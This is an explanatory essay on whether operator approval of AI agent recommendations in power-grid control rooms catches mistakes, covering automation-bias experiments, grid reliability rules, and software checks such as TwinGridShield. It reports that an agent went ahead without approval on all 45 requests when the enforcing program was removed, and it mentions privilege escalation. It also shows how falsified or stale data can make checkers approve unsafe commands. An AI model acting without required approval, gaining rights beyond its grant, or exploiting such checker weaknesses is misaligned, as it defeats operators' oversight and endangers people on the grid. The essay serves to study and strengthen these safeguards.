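Most people who write about agents in control rooms want a person to approve what the agent proposes. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, call human oversight crucial, and the December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners makes humans responsible for physical safety. But approval can mean at least four things: that the operator saw the recommendation, understood what it would do, could have refused it in time, or is answerable for the result. A log entry with the operator's name usually proves only that somebody is answerable.

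Suppose two lines supply a small town, line 8 from Elm substation and line 9 from Oak substation. Line 9 trips during a storm at 02:08. At 02:14, line 7, which feeds Elm, is overloaded and could trip within minutes. An agent working from data collected at 02:05 proposes opening breaker 34 at Elm, which would disconnect line 8. This would be reasonable if line 9 were still in service, because the town would draw all its power through line 9 and line 7 would carry less. With line 9 out, opening the breaker would black out the town.

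The prompt on the operator's screen reads "Relieve line 7 (6 actions)". The fifth action operates breaker 34, but she would have to expand the list to see it. The state of line 9 is on a different display. The prompt expires after 40 seconds, but checking six operations properly takes several minutes. She presses "approve", the town loses power, and the log records her approval at 02:14:31.

The utility's rules make her answerable for every command released under her login, but she never saw the action that did the damage. Even if she had expanded the list, she would have had to look up line 9 to understand the effect, and 40 seconds was too short to investigate a suspicion. She could have let the prompt expire, but with line 7 about to trip, that probably looked like the more dangerous choice.

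A utility can check what operators see by recording what was on the screen and for how long. It can check whether they understand a command only by asking them, before they release it, what it will do. It can find out whether they have time to refuse by comparing how long a proper check takes with how long the software allows. Making someone answerable takes only a policy document, so a utility may be tempted to do that and skip the checks.

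Holding people accountable seems to make them more careful. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found in 2000 that people made fewer mistakes with an automated aid when experimenters held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Accountability helps only if the person has something to check and enough time to check it.

### Does approval leave the risk as it was?

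A utility might argue that if operators must approve each command, using the agent doesn't change the risk. Operators already decide which commands to send, and the agent only makes suggestions, which they can refuse. On this view, no command reaches the equipment unless an operator would have sent it anyway.

The weak point in relying on human approval is the assumption that operators who review a finished command will notice a mistake as reliably as they would have avoided it when working out the command themselves. They can do so only if they have evidence that doesn't come from the agent, have enough time to use it, and stay just as alert even though most of the agent's recommendations are right.

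Operators who work out a command themselves have to look up switch positions, tags and loadings. A reviewer can instead read the agent's explanation, which will fit the recommendation even if the agent used old data. The SCADA display is better evidence because the language model didn't write it, although a broken sensor would make both the display and the agent's data wrong. A phone call to someone at the substation avoids both problems. In Florida in 2008, the dispatcher could only have learned from the engineer on site that the backup protection was off.

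Suppose that during a storm the agent makes 60 recommendations an hour and a proper check takes four minutes. The operator can check only 15 of them. If she picks those 15 at random, catches 90% of the mistakes in them and approves the other 45 unread, she catches 22.5% of all mistakes on average. She would do better by checking the riskiest recommendations, if the prompts make clear which those are.

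Rodiles Delgado, Alanis Komiyama and colleagues, in *Human-Aware Multi-Agent Cyber Defense for Distributed Nuclear Operational Technology Systems* (2026), describe agents that look for security weaknesses in simulated small nuclear reactors. They want people involved wherever actions have direct physical consequences, but note that scale, limited visibility and cognitive load constrain those people. The same flood of alarms that makes operators want an agent also makes it doubtful that the person approving its commands can keep up.

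### What people do with wrong advice

In a 1999 experiment on alertness, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task, with or without an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it did not report, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments that they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

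Professionals are also susceptible. The same group showed airline pilots in a simulator a false engine-fire warning. Nearly all the pilots who received it shut the engine down, even though the other indicators showed nothing wrong.

Experiments on process control are closer to a grid operator's job. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some students experienced wrong diagnoses during training, while others only heard that the aid could fail. Those who had experienced failures checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely.

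Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch used a similar simulation in 2012 and found three ways in which people came to accept a wrong diagnosis. Some didn't check all the relevant readings, some saw a contradiction but discounted it, and some looked at the right readings without taking them in. Screen logs can't reveal the third failure, because they can show that an operator opened the relay's waveform record but not that she noticed what was in it.

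It is uncertain how far these results apply to a triage agent. Most of the participants were students, and the aids gave short verdicts. A language model adds a fluent explanation, which could make bad advice more convincing, or easier to reject if the explanation contains an obvious error. No published experiment seems to have tested how often grid operators accept wrong advice from a language model, and NRT-Bench had no human approver.

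The recent figures on how people handle agents' requests come from software work. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. It also found that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong. This is sensible for code, where a programmer can usually restore the previous version, but it would be a bad habit when operating a disconnect switch, where the effects of a mistake may not be reversible.

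The 93% approval rate doesn't prove that the users were careless. If 93% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve exactly 93%. Judging the users' care requires knowing how many of the harmful requests they approved, which can't be calculated from the overall rate. Similarly, a utility that tracks only how often its operators accept recommendations won't know how often they accept bad ones.

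### Counting the wrong commands that get through

If an agent recommends N commands, a fraction e of them are wrong, and reviewers catch a fraction d of the wrong ones, the number of wrong commands that reach the equipment is

N × e × (1 − d).

The table uses invented error and detection rates for 1,000 recommended commands a month.

| Agent's error rate | Wrong recommendations | Get through if reviewers catch 95% | If they catch 80% | If they catch 60% |
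|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 2.5 | 10 | 20 |
| 2% | 20 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.2% | 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Suppose that before the utility had an agent, its operators worked out 400 commands a month and got two of them (0.5%) wrong. If an agent makes 1,000 recommendations a month and 2% are wrong, reviewers have to catch 90% of the 20 mistakes to keep the number of wrong commands at two. If only 0.2% are wrong, reviewers could approve everything unread and the number would still be two. The argument that approval leaves the risk unchanged could therefore be right for a very accurate agent, but because of the agent's accuracy rather than the approval.

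Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of mistakes as the agent improves, because they have less reason to expect them. If the agent gets 5% of commands wrong and reviewers catch 95% of those mistakes, 2.5 wrong commands get through per 1,000 issued. If the error rate falls to 1% but reviewers catch only 60%, four get through. The experiments make some drop in the catch rate plausible, but they don't show that it would be this large.

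Operators will also reject some good recommendations. Suppose they catch 90% of the 20 wrong ones and mistakenly reject 3% of the 980 right ones. They then reject 18 recommendations correctly and about 29 incorrectly. An operator who later checks her rejections will find that most were mistaken, and she may start to object less.

The formula also assumes that every mistake is equally easy to catch. A reviewer can easily reject a recommendation to open a breaker that doesn't exist, but a recommendation to open the twin of the right breaker looks normal, and the reviewer could miss the mistake for the same reason the agent did. A utility should therefore measure separately how often reviewers catch mistakes that could injure someone, even if these are a small part of the total.

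### Approvals that catch more mistakes

One option is to show operators the raw evidence and have them decide before they see the recommendation. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested related designs with 199 people, who chose ingredient substitutions for meals with help from a simulated AI. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they had to decide first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it than when it appeared immediately with an explanation. They also liked these designs least. The task was very different from control-room work, but the result suggests that adding an explanation to the prompt isn't enough to keep operators from accepting wrong recommendations.

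On the stormy night, the operator would first see the loading of line 7 and the states of lines 8 and 9, and would enter what she wanted to do. She might well notice that line 9 was dead. If she and the agent each made a mistake 2% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be wrong in about 1 case in 2,500. They would disagree in roughly 4% of cases, which somebody could investigate. But the agent would save her no time, because she would do the whole job herself. A utility would probably use this design only for commands that could hurt somebody or remove N-1 security.

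A simpler check is to have the operator restate the command. Writing what will happen, such as "line 8 dead, town supplied by line 9", gives her a reason to look at line 9, whereas copying "open breaker 34" shows only that she can read the number. Control rooms already do something similar by phone. *Communications*, a set of rules from the Washington State utility Snohomish PUD, requires three spoken exchanges when someone changes the state of equipment, so that "information and understanding" reach the other person reliably. Nobody seems to have measured how well restating a command works when an agent proposed it.

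The evidence for adding a second reviewer is discouraging. In 2000, Skitka and her colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone and found the crews just as likely to miss events that an automated aid had missed and to follow its wrong directions. A second person, like a second language model, can make the same mistakes as the first, especially if both look at the same screen. A reviewer with different evidence, such as a technician standing next to the breaker, would be more useful.

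Training operators with an agent that sometimes fails would probably help, given what Bahner and colleagues found. It also lets the utility measure how often operators catch mistakes, because the trainers know which recommendations are wrong. The training belongs in a simulator, since a planted mistake that an operator missed in the live system would reach the equipment unless something else blocked it. The utility will need many planted mistakes to get a precise measurement. If operators catch 45 of 50, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%, which is too wide a range to show whether they meet a 90% target.

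### Who may give an instruction in North America

NERC's glossary defines an Operating Instruction as a command by operating personnel responsible for the real-time operation of the bulk power system to change or preserve the state of its equipment. Discussing possible options doesn't count. An agent's recommendation therefore becomes an Operating Instruction only when a person with that responsibility adopts it and gives the command.

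NERC's *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols* (COM-002-4) sets out how control-room operators must communicate. It covers instructions from transmission operators, reliability coordinators (who oversee a wide area) and balancing authorities (who match supply and demand). These organisations must train each operator on their communication rules before the operator issues an instruction. FERC's *Communications Reliability Standards*, the 2015 order that approved COM-002-4, lists three-part communication among the standard's benefits.

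When one person gives another a spoken instruction, the receiver must repeat it, "not necessarily verbatim", or ask to hear it again. The issuer then confirms the repetition or corrects it. Letting receivers use their own words is a good choice because they can't paraphrase an instruction without understanding at least part of it.

The repeat-back rule applies only to spoken instructions between two people. If an operator approves a prompt and software sends the command to a breaker, no person receives the command and repeats it back. That is already true of ordinary SCADA commands, so agents didn't create the gap. But a utility that replaces phone calls with messages from an agent would remove a check that the standard requires for those calls. For written instructions sent to several recipients at once, the issuer has to confirm only that at least one of them received the message.

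Repeating an instruction also doesn't check whether it is correct. If an operator reads the wrong breaker number from an agent's draft and the technician repeats it accurately, both have followed the rule. Repeating a step doesn't ensure that it is carried out either. The technician in Arizona in 2011 skipped steps, all of which he had repeated correctly.

A NERC standard requires organisations that issue instructions to assess, at least once every twelve months, whether their operators follow the communication rules and whether the rules work. This requirement doesn't mention AI, but a utility could easily review a sample of approved AI recommendations at the same time, provided it had saved them. The standard requires organisations to keep voice recordings for at least 90 days, but not to record what software recommended before the operator spoke.

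NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* (PER-003-2) also requires certified system operators to staff the real-time positions that perform reliability-related tasks. Anyone without a certificate must work under the direct supervision of a certified operator at that position, who has "ultimate responsibility" for the tasks. The New Brunswick Energy and Utilities Board in Canada lists the same version in its *Reliability Standards*.

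PER-003-2 applies to people, and an agent can't hold a certificate. The certified operator at the desk would most likely answer for an agent's work much as she answers for a trainee's. But she can listen to a trainee's phone call and interrupt. If an agent gives her 40 seconds to review six actions, she has the same responsibility but far less ability to supervise. These standards apply to the bulk system, so they don't cover many local distribution breakers.

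### The EU and New York

The European Union's AI Act lists AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply as high-risk. The Act as passed in 2024 defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property.

The Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, override their output and stop them. The organisation that uses the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties go beyond recording who approved a recommendation. They come close to requiring that reviewers understand it and can refuse it, but they don't specify what share of the system's errors reviewers must catch.

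The duties were supposed to apply from August 2026. An amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reported that month. The duties for the listed uses, including electricity supply, now apply from 2 December 2027, so a utility can put a triage agent into service in 2026 without having to meet them yet.

Some triage agents may not count as high-risk. There is a strong case that a tool that can reclose breakers after a protection trip is a safety component, since a failure could energize a line with people on it. The vendor of a tool that only sorts alarms could argue that the tool isn't a safety component, or that the Act exempts it because it merely prepares a human assessment. But such a tool could still bury a warning like breaker 12's gas-pressure alarm.

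On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses within 60 days, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The utilities must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted governance frameworks. The commission's concerns include hallucinations, configuration errors and "functional brittleness".

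The order sensibly covers systems that make recommendations as well as those that make decisions, so a utility can't leave an alarm assistant out of its inventory because a person has the final say. But an inventory entry that reads "operator approves all actions" could describe either a careful review or the 40-second prompt at Elm. To tell them apart, the commission would have to ask how long operators have to decide, what evidence they see, and how many planted mistakes they catch.

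## Automatic checks before a command is released

The operator at Elm had 40 seconds for a check that takes a person several minutes. A power-flow program with the current state of line 9 could have done it in a fraction of a second and shown that the town would lose power. Software can test every command this way, and its checks don't become less thorough because the agent is usually right. But it depends on accurate data and tests only the conditions programmed into it.

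The table lists four automatic checks, starting with the one that needs the least information about the grid.

| Check | An error it stops | An error it lets through | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No write credentials | The agent closes breaker 12 | The agent advises closing breaker 12, and an operator does it | Correct account rights |
| A closed list of typed commands | The agent disables a relay that keeps tripping | The agent opens breaker 42 instead of breaker 41 | A list without dangerous functions |
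| Limits from the work order | The agent opens breaker 23, which isn't in the order | The order itself names the wrong breaker | A correct and current order |
| Simulation on a grid model | The agent opens a line and overloads another | The agent energizes a line that a crew is working on | Accurate measurements, ratings and network layout |

### Accounts and typed commands

An agent with a read-only account can't operate a breaker, even if it badly misreads an alarm or a ticket. But keeping the account read-only is hard. In a programming example from *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), a login token limited to reading one code repository would have prevented an attack, but the user's next task needed write permission. A common, broader type of token gives the agent around 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and covers all of the user's repositories.

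CISA (2026) lists privilege escalation, in which software ends up with more rights than it should have, among the risks of agentic AI. A triage agent that starts with read access could gain control rights this way as soon as an operator wants it to transfer load.

It is safer to keep the control credentials in a separate program and let the agent send that program only typed commands, which have fixed fields such as an operation ("open line") and a line number. The program rejects any operation that isn't on its list, any device that doesn't exist and any value outside a set range. If the list has no command for disabling a relay, the agent can't repeat the Florida engineer's mistake.

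*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) tests checks of this kind on an assistant for transmission control rooms. The assistant works with a model of the Greek network that has 46 transmission lines. The language model can either request one of nine listed tools or give a final answer. A separate program checks the tool's name and arguments, and stops the run after five steps. For three of the tools, it also waits for an operator to approve the request. Each approval covers a single use of that tool with exactly those arguments, and expires after five minutes. The program fills in the numbers in each answer from the calculated results, so the model can't misquote a line's loading.

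The researchers ran 118 tasks five times each, some with hostile instructions or corrupted data, and the program enforced its rules in all 590 runs. The rules also held in 1,416 runs with four different models. When the researchers removed the program, the same model went ahead without approval on all 45 requests that required it. They also switched off individual checks, and without the check on arguments, 18 of 36 malformed requests went ahead. All the checks together added only 12 to 16 milliseconds to a request.

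These rules don't test whether a valid request is the right one. In 11 of 310 runs, the model chose the wrong tool or argument, for example by simulating the neighbouring hour or reading the solar column instead of the wind column. Three times, a task called for two lines and the model proposed only one, which is still a valid request. The results are also weak evidence about human approval, because a test program gave it automatically. None of the nine tools operates equipment, and the three that needed approval were a line-outage simulation and two forecasts.

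### Limits from the work order

If the list of allowed commands includes "open breaker", the agent can open any breaker. For the job on line 2, a utility could narrow the permission to breakers 21, 22 and 51, on Tuesday from 09:00 to 15:00, in the sequence given in the switching order. The software would then block commands to breaker 23 or to the other breaker 22, at Cedar, and any attempt to start the job on Wednesday.

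*ToolFence* (2026) describes a similar method for general-purpose agents. Before the agent reads any outside text, the system turns the user's request into a set of limits. For sensitive fields, such as the recipient of a payment, the exact value must come from the request or another approved source. Breaker numbers could be restricted the same way, so a vendor's notice that the agent found later couldn't add a breaker to the job.

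However, ToolFence uses a language model to turn the request into limits, and that model can misread the request too. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured how often models make this kind of error on office tasks. A small language model, trained on 500 examples, chose which of 15 permissions each of 100 new tasks needed. It granted at least one unnecessary permission in 23% of tasks and withheld at least one necessary permission in 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, granted too much in 42% and too little in 11%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should withhold a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks. Neither model met this standard at any setting tested.

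Utilities can avoid much of this problem for planned work, because a switching order already contains breaker numbers that ordinary software can copy without interpreting prose. The software would still miss a condition that exists only in an engineer's email, such as keeping line 5 in service. During incident triage there may be no order to copy from, so the limits would have to come from standing emergency procedures, which are necessarily broader.

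### How TwinGridShield decides

The last check in the table is to simulate the command before releasing it. Al-Refai and colleagues list the limited use of formal verification and run-time monitoring as a recurring gap in agents for critical systems. Md Fazley Rafy of West Virginia University attempts to fill this gap for the grid in *TwinGridShield*, published in August 2026.

The agent has no credentials for the equipment. It sends typed commands to a checking program, which accepts only four: change a generator's output, open a line, cut some load, or do nothing. None of them closes a line, so the agent can't energize one that a crew is working on. It also couldn't put line 12 back into service after a lightning strike. A utility that added a closing command would need a separate check for tags and earths, because the simulation has no information about people.

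The release rule is

G(x, a) = 1[a is well formed] × 1[f̂(x, a) is in S].

Here x is the estimated state of the grid, a is the proposed command, f̂(x, a) is the state the grid model predicts after the command, and S is the set of safe states. Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false, so G is 1 only if both statements are true. If G is 1, the program releases the command. If G is 0, it sends nothing to the equipment, lists the limits the command would have broken, and passes the case to a person or to a separately certified controller.

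To predict the next state, the program copies the current one, applies the command to the copy and solves the DC power-flow equations:

f = B A θ

p = Aᵀ f

The vector θ contains the voltage angle at each bus, or connection point. A is a table of which buses each line connects, and B contains each line's susceptance, a measure of how easily power flows through it. The first equation gives the flow f on every line, which is b × (θᵢ − θⱼ) for a line with susceptance b between buses i and j. The second equation requires the flows leaving each bus to add up to p, the power that generators feed in there minus the power that customers use. Both equations ignore losses and assume normal voltages. They are called "DC" because they resemble the equations for a direct-current circuit, although the grid runs on alternating current.

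For example, a power plant at bus 1 supplies a town at bus 3 that uses 90 megawatts. One line runs directly to the town, and two more form a longer route through bus 2. Each line has a susceptance of 1,000 megawatts per radian and a rating of 80 megawatts. An angle of 0.06 radians between the plant and the town sends 60 megawatts along the direct line. Each line of the longer route has half that angle across it, so the route carries 30 megawatts. If the agent proposes opening the direct line, the program calculates that all 90 megawatts would take the longer route. That exceeds the 80-megawatt rating of each line on that route, so G is 0.

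A state belongs to S if it meets four conditions:

- the network stays connected and the equations have a solution
- no line carries more than its rating
- every generator stays within its limits
- the load cut, both in total and at critical sites, stays within fixed budgets.

Rafy's proposition is that no released command leads to a state outside S, given three assumptions:

1. Every request to the equipment passes through G.
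2. The equipment carries out only released commands.
3. The model exactly predicts the quantities that S uses.

By assumptions 1 and 2, commands can reach the equipment only through the program. The program releases a command only if the predicted state is in S. By assumption 3, the real state matches the prediction, so it is also in S.

The guarantee is only as reliable as its three assumptions. The first fails if the agent also has an operator's SCADA login, and the second fails if another program can send commands to the same breaker. The third never holds exactly, and it can fail badly when the data is old. At Elm, the agent's grid data was nine minutes old, and a checker using the same data would have approved the command.

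### The 14-bus study

Rafy tested the program on a standard network with 14 buses, five generators and 20 lines and transformers. The standard data didn't include suitable ratings, so he rated each line and transformer at 35% above its normal flow, or at 25 megawatts if that was higher. He then ran 500 benign trials and 500 trials with attacks, with varying loads.

A random generator, not a language model, proposed the commands. Rafy set it to choose an unsafe command with a probability of 84% in the attacked trials and 6% in the benign ones. The 421 unsafe proposals it produced in the attacked trials therefore don't measure how easily hidden instructions mislead an agent.

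TwinGridShield released none of the 421 proposals. A format check alone released all of them because every proposal was well formed, and a filter that looked for suspicious text released 210. TwinGridShield also released every safe command in the benign trials, and it typically took 0.18 milliseconds per decision.

The zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because the grid model that judged the proposals had also labelled them safe or unsafe. A correctly written program could hardly have passed a proposal labelled unsafe or blocked one labelled safe. Rafy acknowledges this and treats the result as a test of whether the software follows its own rule. That test is useful, but it doesn't show how the rule would perform on a real grid.

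### When the grid model is wrong

Rafy's second experiment is more informative. The checker kept its original model, while the simulated grid differed from that model by a known amount. The table shows the share of unsafe commands that the checker accepted.

| Difference from the model | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual loads are higher or lower by up to this much | 1.94% | 4.02% | 5.63% |
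| Actual line ratings are all lower by this much | 10.24% | 16.85% | 30.09% |

Load errors partly cancel because some loads are higher than the model's values and others are lower, but the rating errors are all in the same direction, so they do not cancel. If the records for the three-bus example gave each line a rating of 100 megawatts instead of 80, the program would release the command to open the direct line, and 90 megawatts would flow through lines that can carry only 80.

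An error of 20% in every rating is possible because one cause can affect them all. Lines cool poorly on a hot, still day, so a model that uses winter ratings would rate every line too high. Models can also drift away from the real process over time, which CISA lists as a risk of using AI in operational technology.

The checker didn't block any safe commands in this experiment, and couldn't have, because the actual ratings were lower than the modelled ones. Any command that was safe on the simulated grid therefore also passed the check. If a model's ratings are too low, the checker will block safe commands.

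Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, points out that the agent and the checker often use the same measurements and records, so they may agree only because both have the same wrong data. Xia simulated a local network with 26 solar installations, where software had to decide whether some of them could export more power without pushing the voltage above its limit. The checker was more thorough than TwinGridShield because it used a full AC power-flow calculation and a statistical test for implausible measurements.

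With correct data, this checker approved 3% of unsafe requests. Ordinary record-keeping errors raised that rate to 42% when the records listed a solar installation on the wrong one of the three conductors, and to 24% when a line's impedance was 60% higher than recorded. The checker approved 95% when an attacker had carefully falsified the solar data.

The statistical test detected larger errors. When the records listed switches in the wrong position, the checker approved no unsafe requests, but it also rejected every safe one and would have kept doing so until someone corrected the records.

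Xia's remedy is to read the voltage at four customer meters that neither the agent nor the checker has used, and add the predicted rise to each reading. The software then makes part of the change and compares the actual rise with the prediction. This reduced unsafe approvals from 42% to 12% for the installation on the wrong conductor and from 24% to 10% for the wrong impedance. For a breaker command, a phone call or a current reading from the far end of the line might serve the same purpose.

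### The next fault

The published rule would not stop an agent from opening one of the three lines that supply the city. Right after the command, the other two would be within their ratings and nobody would have lost power. All four conditions would hold, so G would be 1. The rule doesn't test the state after a further fault, when the danger would arise.

A stricter rule would also require the predicted state to be N-1 secure, and it would block this command. On the 14-bus network, the extra test would add a few dozen calculations and probably take several milliseconds. The test would take longer on a large grid, but the grid's EMS already runs this kind of study. Rafy lists contingency analysis as future work.

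The stricter rule would block too many commands if applied literally. One bus in the 14-bus network is connected by a single branch, so losing that branch always disconnects the bus, and no command could pass. A real grid may also fail the N-1 test after a storm trips a line, whatever the operator does next. A workable version would block only commands that add a violation or worsen an existing one.

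The rule also checks only one command at a time. Each of the eight transfers to Birch would have passed, because the overload appeared only when demand rose in the evening.

### Is the language model still needed?

A program that can identify safe commands could also test every command on its list and choose the best one. At 0.18 milliseconds per command, testing 1,000 would take about a fifth of a second. Conventional optimisation software already chooses generator outputs without a language model, so a utility with a good checker may not need one.

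*Neuro-Agentic Control* (Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for a water-treatment plant that supports this objection, probably unintentionally. The controller combines a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with TimesFM, a model that forecasts measurements. If TimesFM predicts that the water level in a tank will rise above 1,000 millimetres, the language model proposes three ways to drain it. Ordinary software rejects proposals outside fixed limits, estimates the effect of the others and chooses the one with the lowest predicted peak. If none would help, it takes no action.

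The software estimates the effect with a simple formula:

new level at step t = forecast level at step t + μ × min(t + 1, δ),

where μ is the change in level per step, negative for draining, and δ is the number of steps. A faster or longer drain can only lower the result. The best choice is therefore always the strongest drain that the limits allow, 60 millimetres per step for 50 steps, and a one-line rule could choose it. In one trial, the best of the language model's proposals was a slow drain that reduced the peak from 1,105 to 1,076 millimetres. By the same formula, the strongest drain would have lowered it by at least 60.

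The controller acted in 8 of 15 trials and brought the forecast below the threshold in five. Two versions that used other forecasting models succeeded in four and two trials. But each version reacted to its own forecasts, and the one with four successes predicted an overflow in only those four trials, so it succeeded every time it acted. All these successes are adjusted forecasts based on recorded plant data with artificial disturbances, and none involved a real tank. Gopali and colleagues acknowledge that the formula leaves out effects such as changing inflow, and suggest replacing it with a proper plant simulator. Each decision took 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, which is fast enough for a tank but much too slow to replace a relay.

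Mylonas and colleagues tested the objection more directly by replacing their language model with a program that matched requests to tools by fixed rules. It chose the right tool in 77.4% of runs, compared with 96.8% for the language model. Most of the gap comes from 12 tasks that needed several steps, which the rule-based program couldn't do because it could take only one step. It chose correctly on 48 of the other 50 tasks (96%), about the same as the language model's rate on those tasks in the main test. However, the researchers had generated the requests from templates, which suits fixed rules, and requests typed by an operator during a storm would be harder to match.

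In Xia's experiments, a simple script that trusted the grid model, combined with the improved checker, released 96% of the solar power that was safe to release. Three Claude models released only 68 to 76% because they were cautious, but their caution also prevented mistakes. In 23 unsafe cases with an installation on the wrong conductor, the script without a checker caused 13 violations, while the Claude models caused four, one and none.

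The objection is strongest where the goal is already a number, such as a water level or a line's loading. Conventional software can search for a remedy in those cases, and a utility should probably use it. A language model is more useful for interpreting a phone call or a ticket to work out which of many safe commands someone wants. But a grid simulation can't check that interpretation, so improving the simulation reduces the need for a language model without making its interpretations any safer.

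### Blocking the right command

Wrongly blocking a command during planned work usually causes some delay. The consequences can be much more serious in an emergency, and the published rule has a particular weakness in emergencies.

Suppose line 7 is carrying 130 megawatts against a rating of 100, and the agent can reduce the flow by 20 megawatts with each command. The first command would bring the flow down to 110, which is still above the rating, so the predicted state is outside S and the program blocks the command. Two commands would have fixed the overload, but the program never releases the first, and the line keeps heating until a person steps in.

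Rafy's experiment with a wrong grid model doesn't measure this problem, because he left out trials in which the grid was already unsafe before the command. At the 20% level, that removed 46 of 1,000 trials with load errors and 159 with rating errors. Excluding them was a sensible way to isolate the checker's mistakes, but they are the trials that most resemble emergencies.

The program could instead release a command if it reduces an existing overload and creates no new violation. Line 7 would then go from 130 to 110 to 90. Budgets for cutting load are harder to relax. Disconnecting part of a town may be the only way to keep power on in the rest of the region, but a faulty agent could also propose it for no good reason. A person should probably decide such cases, with the help of TwinGridShield's list of broken limits. The relays that automatically disconnect customers when the frequency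 drops, as they did in Florida, have to act faster than a person can decide and should stay independent of the checker.

Safety margins make wrong blocks more common. In Xia's study, a margin of half a percent below the voltage limit made the ordinary checker reject 51% of safe requests. A version with fresh meter readings and a trial step rejected 22%. The study deliberately used only requests close to the limit, so these rates would be much lower in everyday operation. Wrong blocks would still be most common when the grid is under the most stress, because safe requests are rejected more often near the limit. With fresh readings but no trial step, the checker rejected 56% of safe requests within a quarter of a percent of the limit and only 1% of those between three quarters and one percent away.

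Operators need a way to send commands that the checker wrongly blocks, and the ordinary SCADA console gives them one, as long as the agent can't use it. If they have to bypass the checker often, they may start to ignore it even when it is right. Before connecting an agent, a utility could estimate how often wrong blocks would occur by running the commands its operators sent during past storms through the checker and counting how many good ones it blocks.
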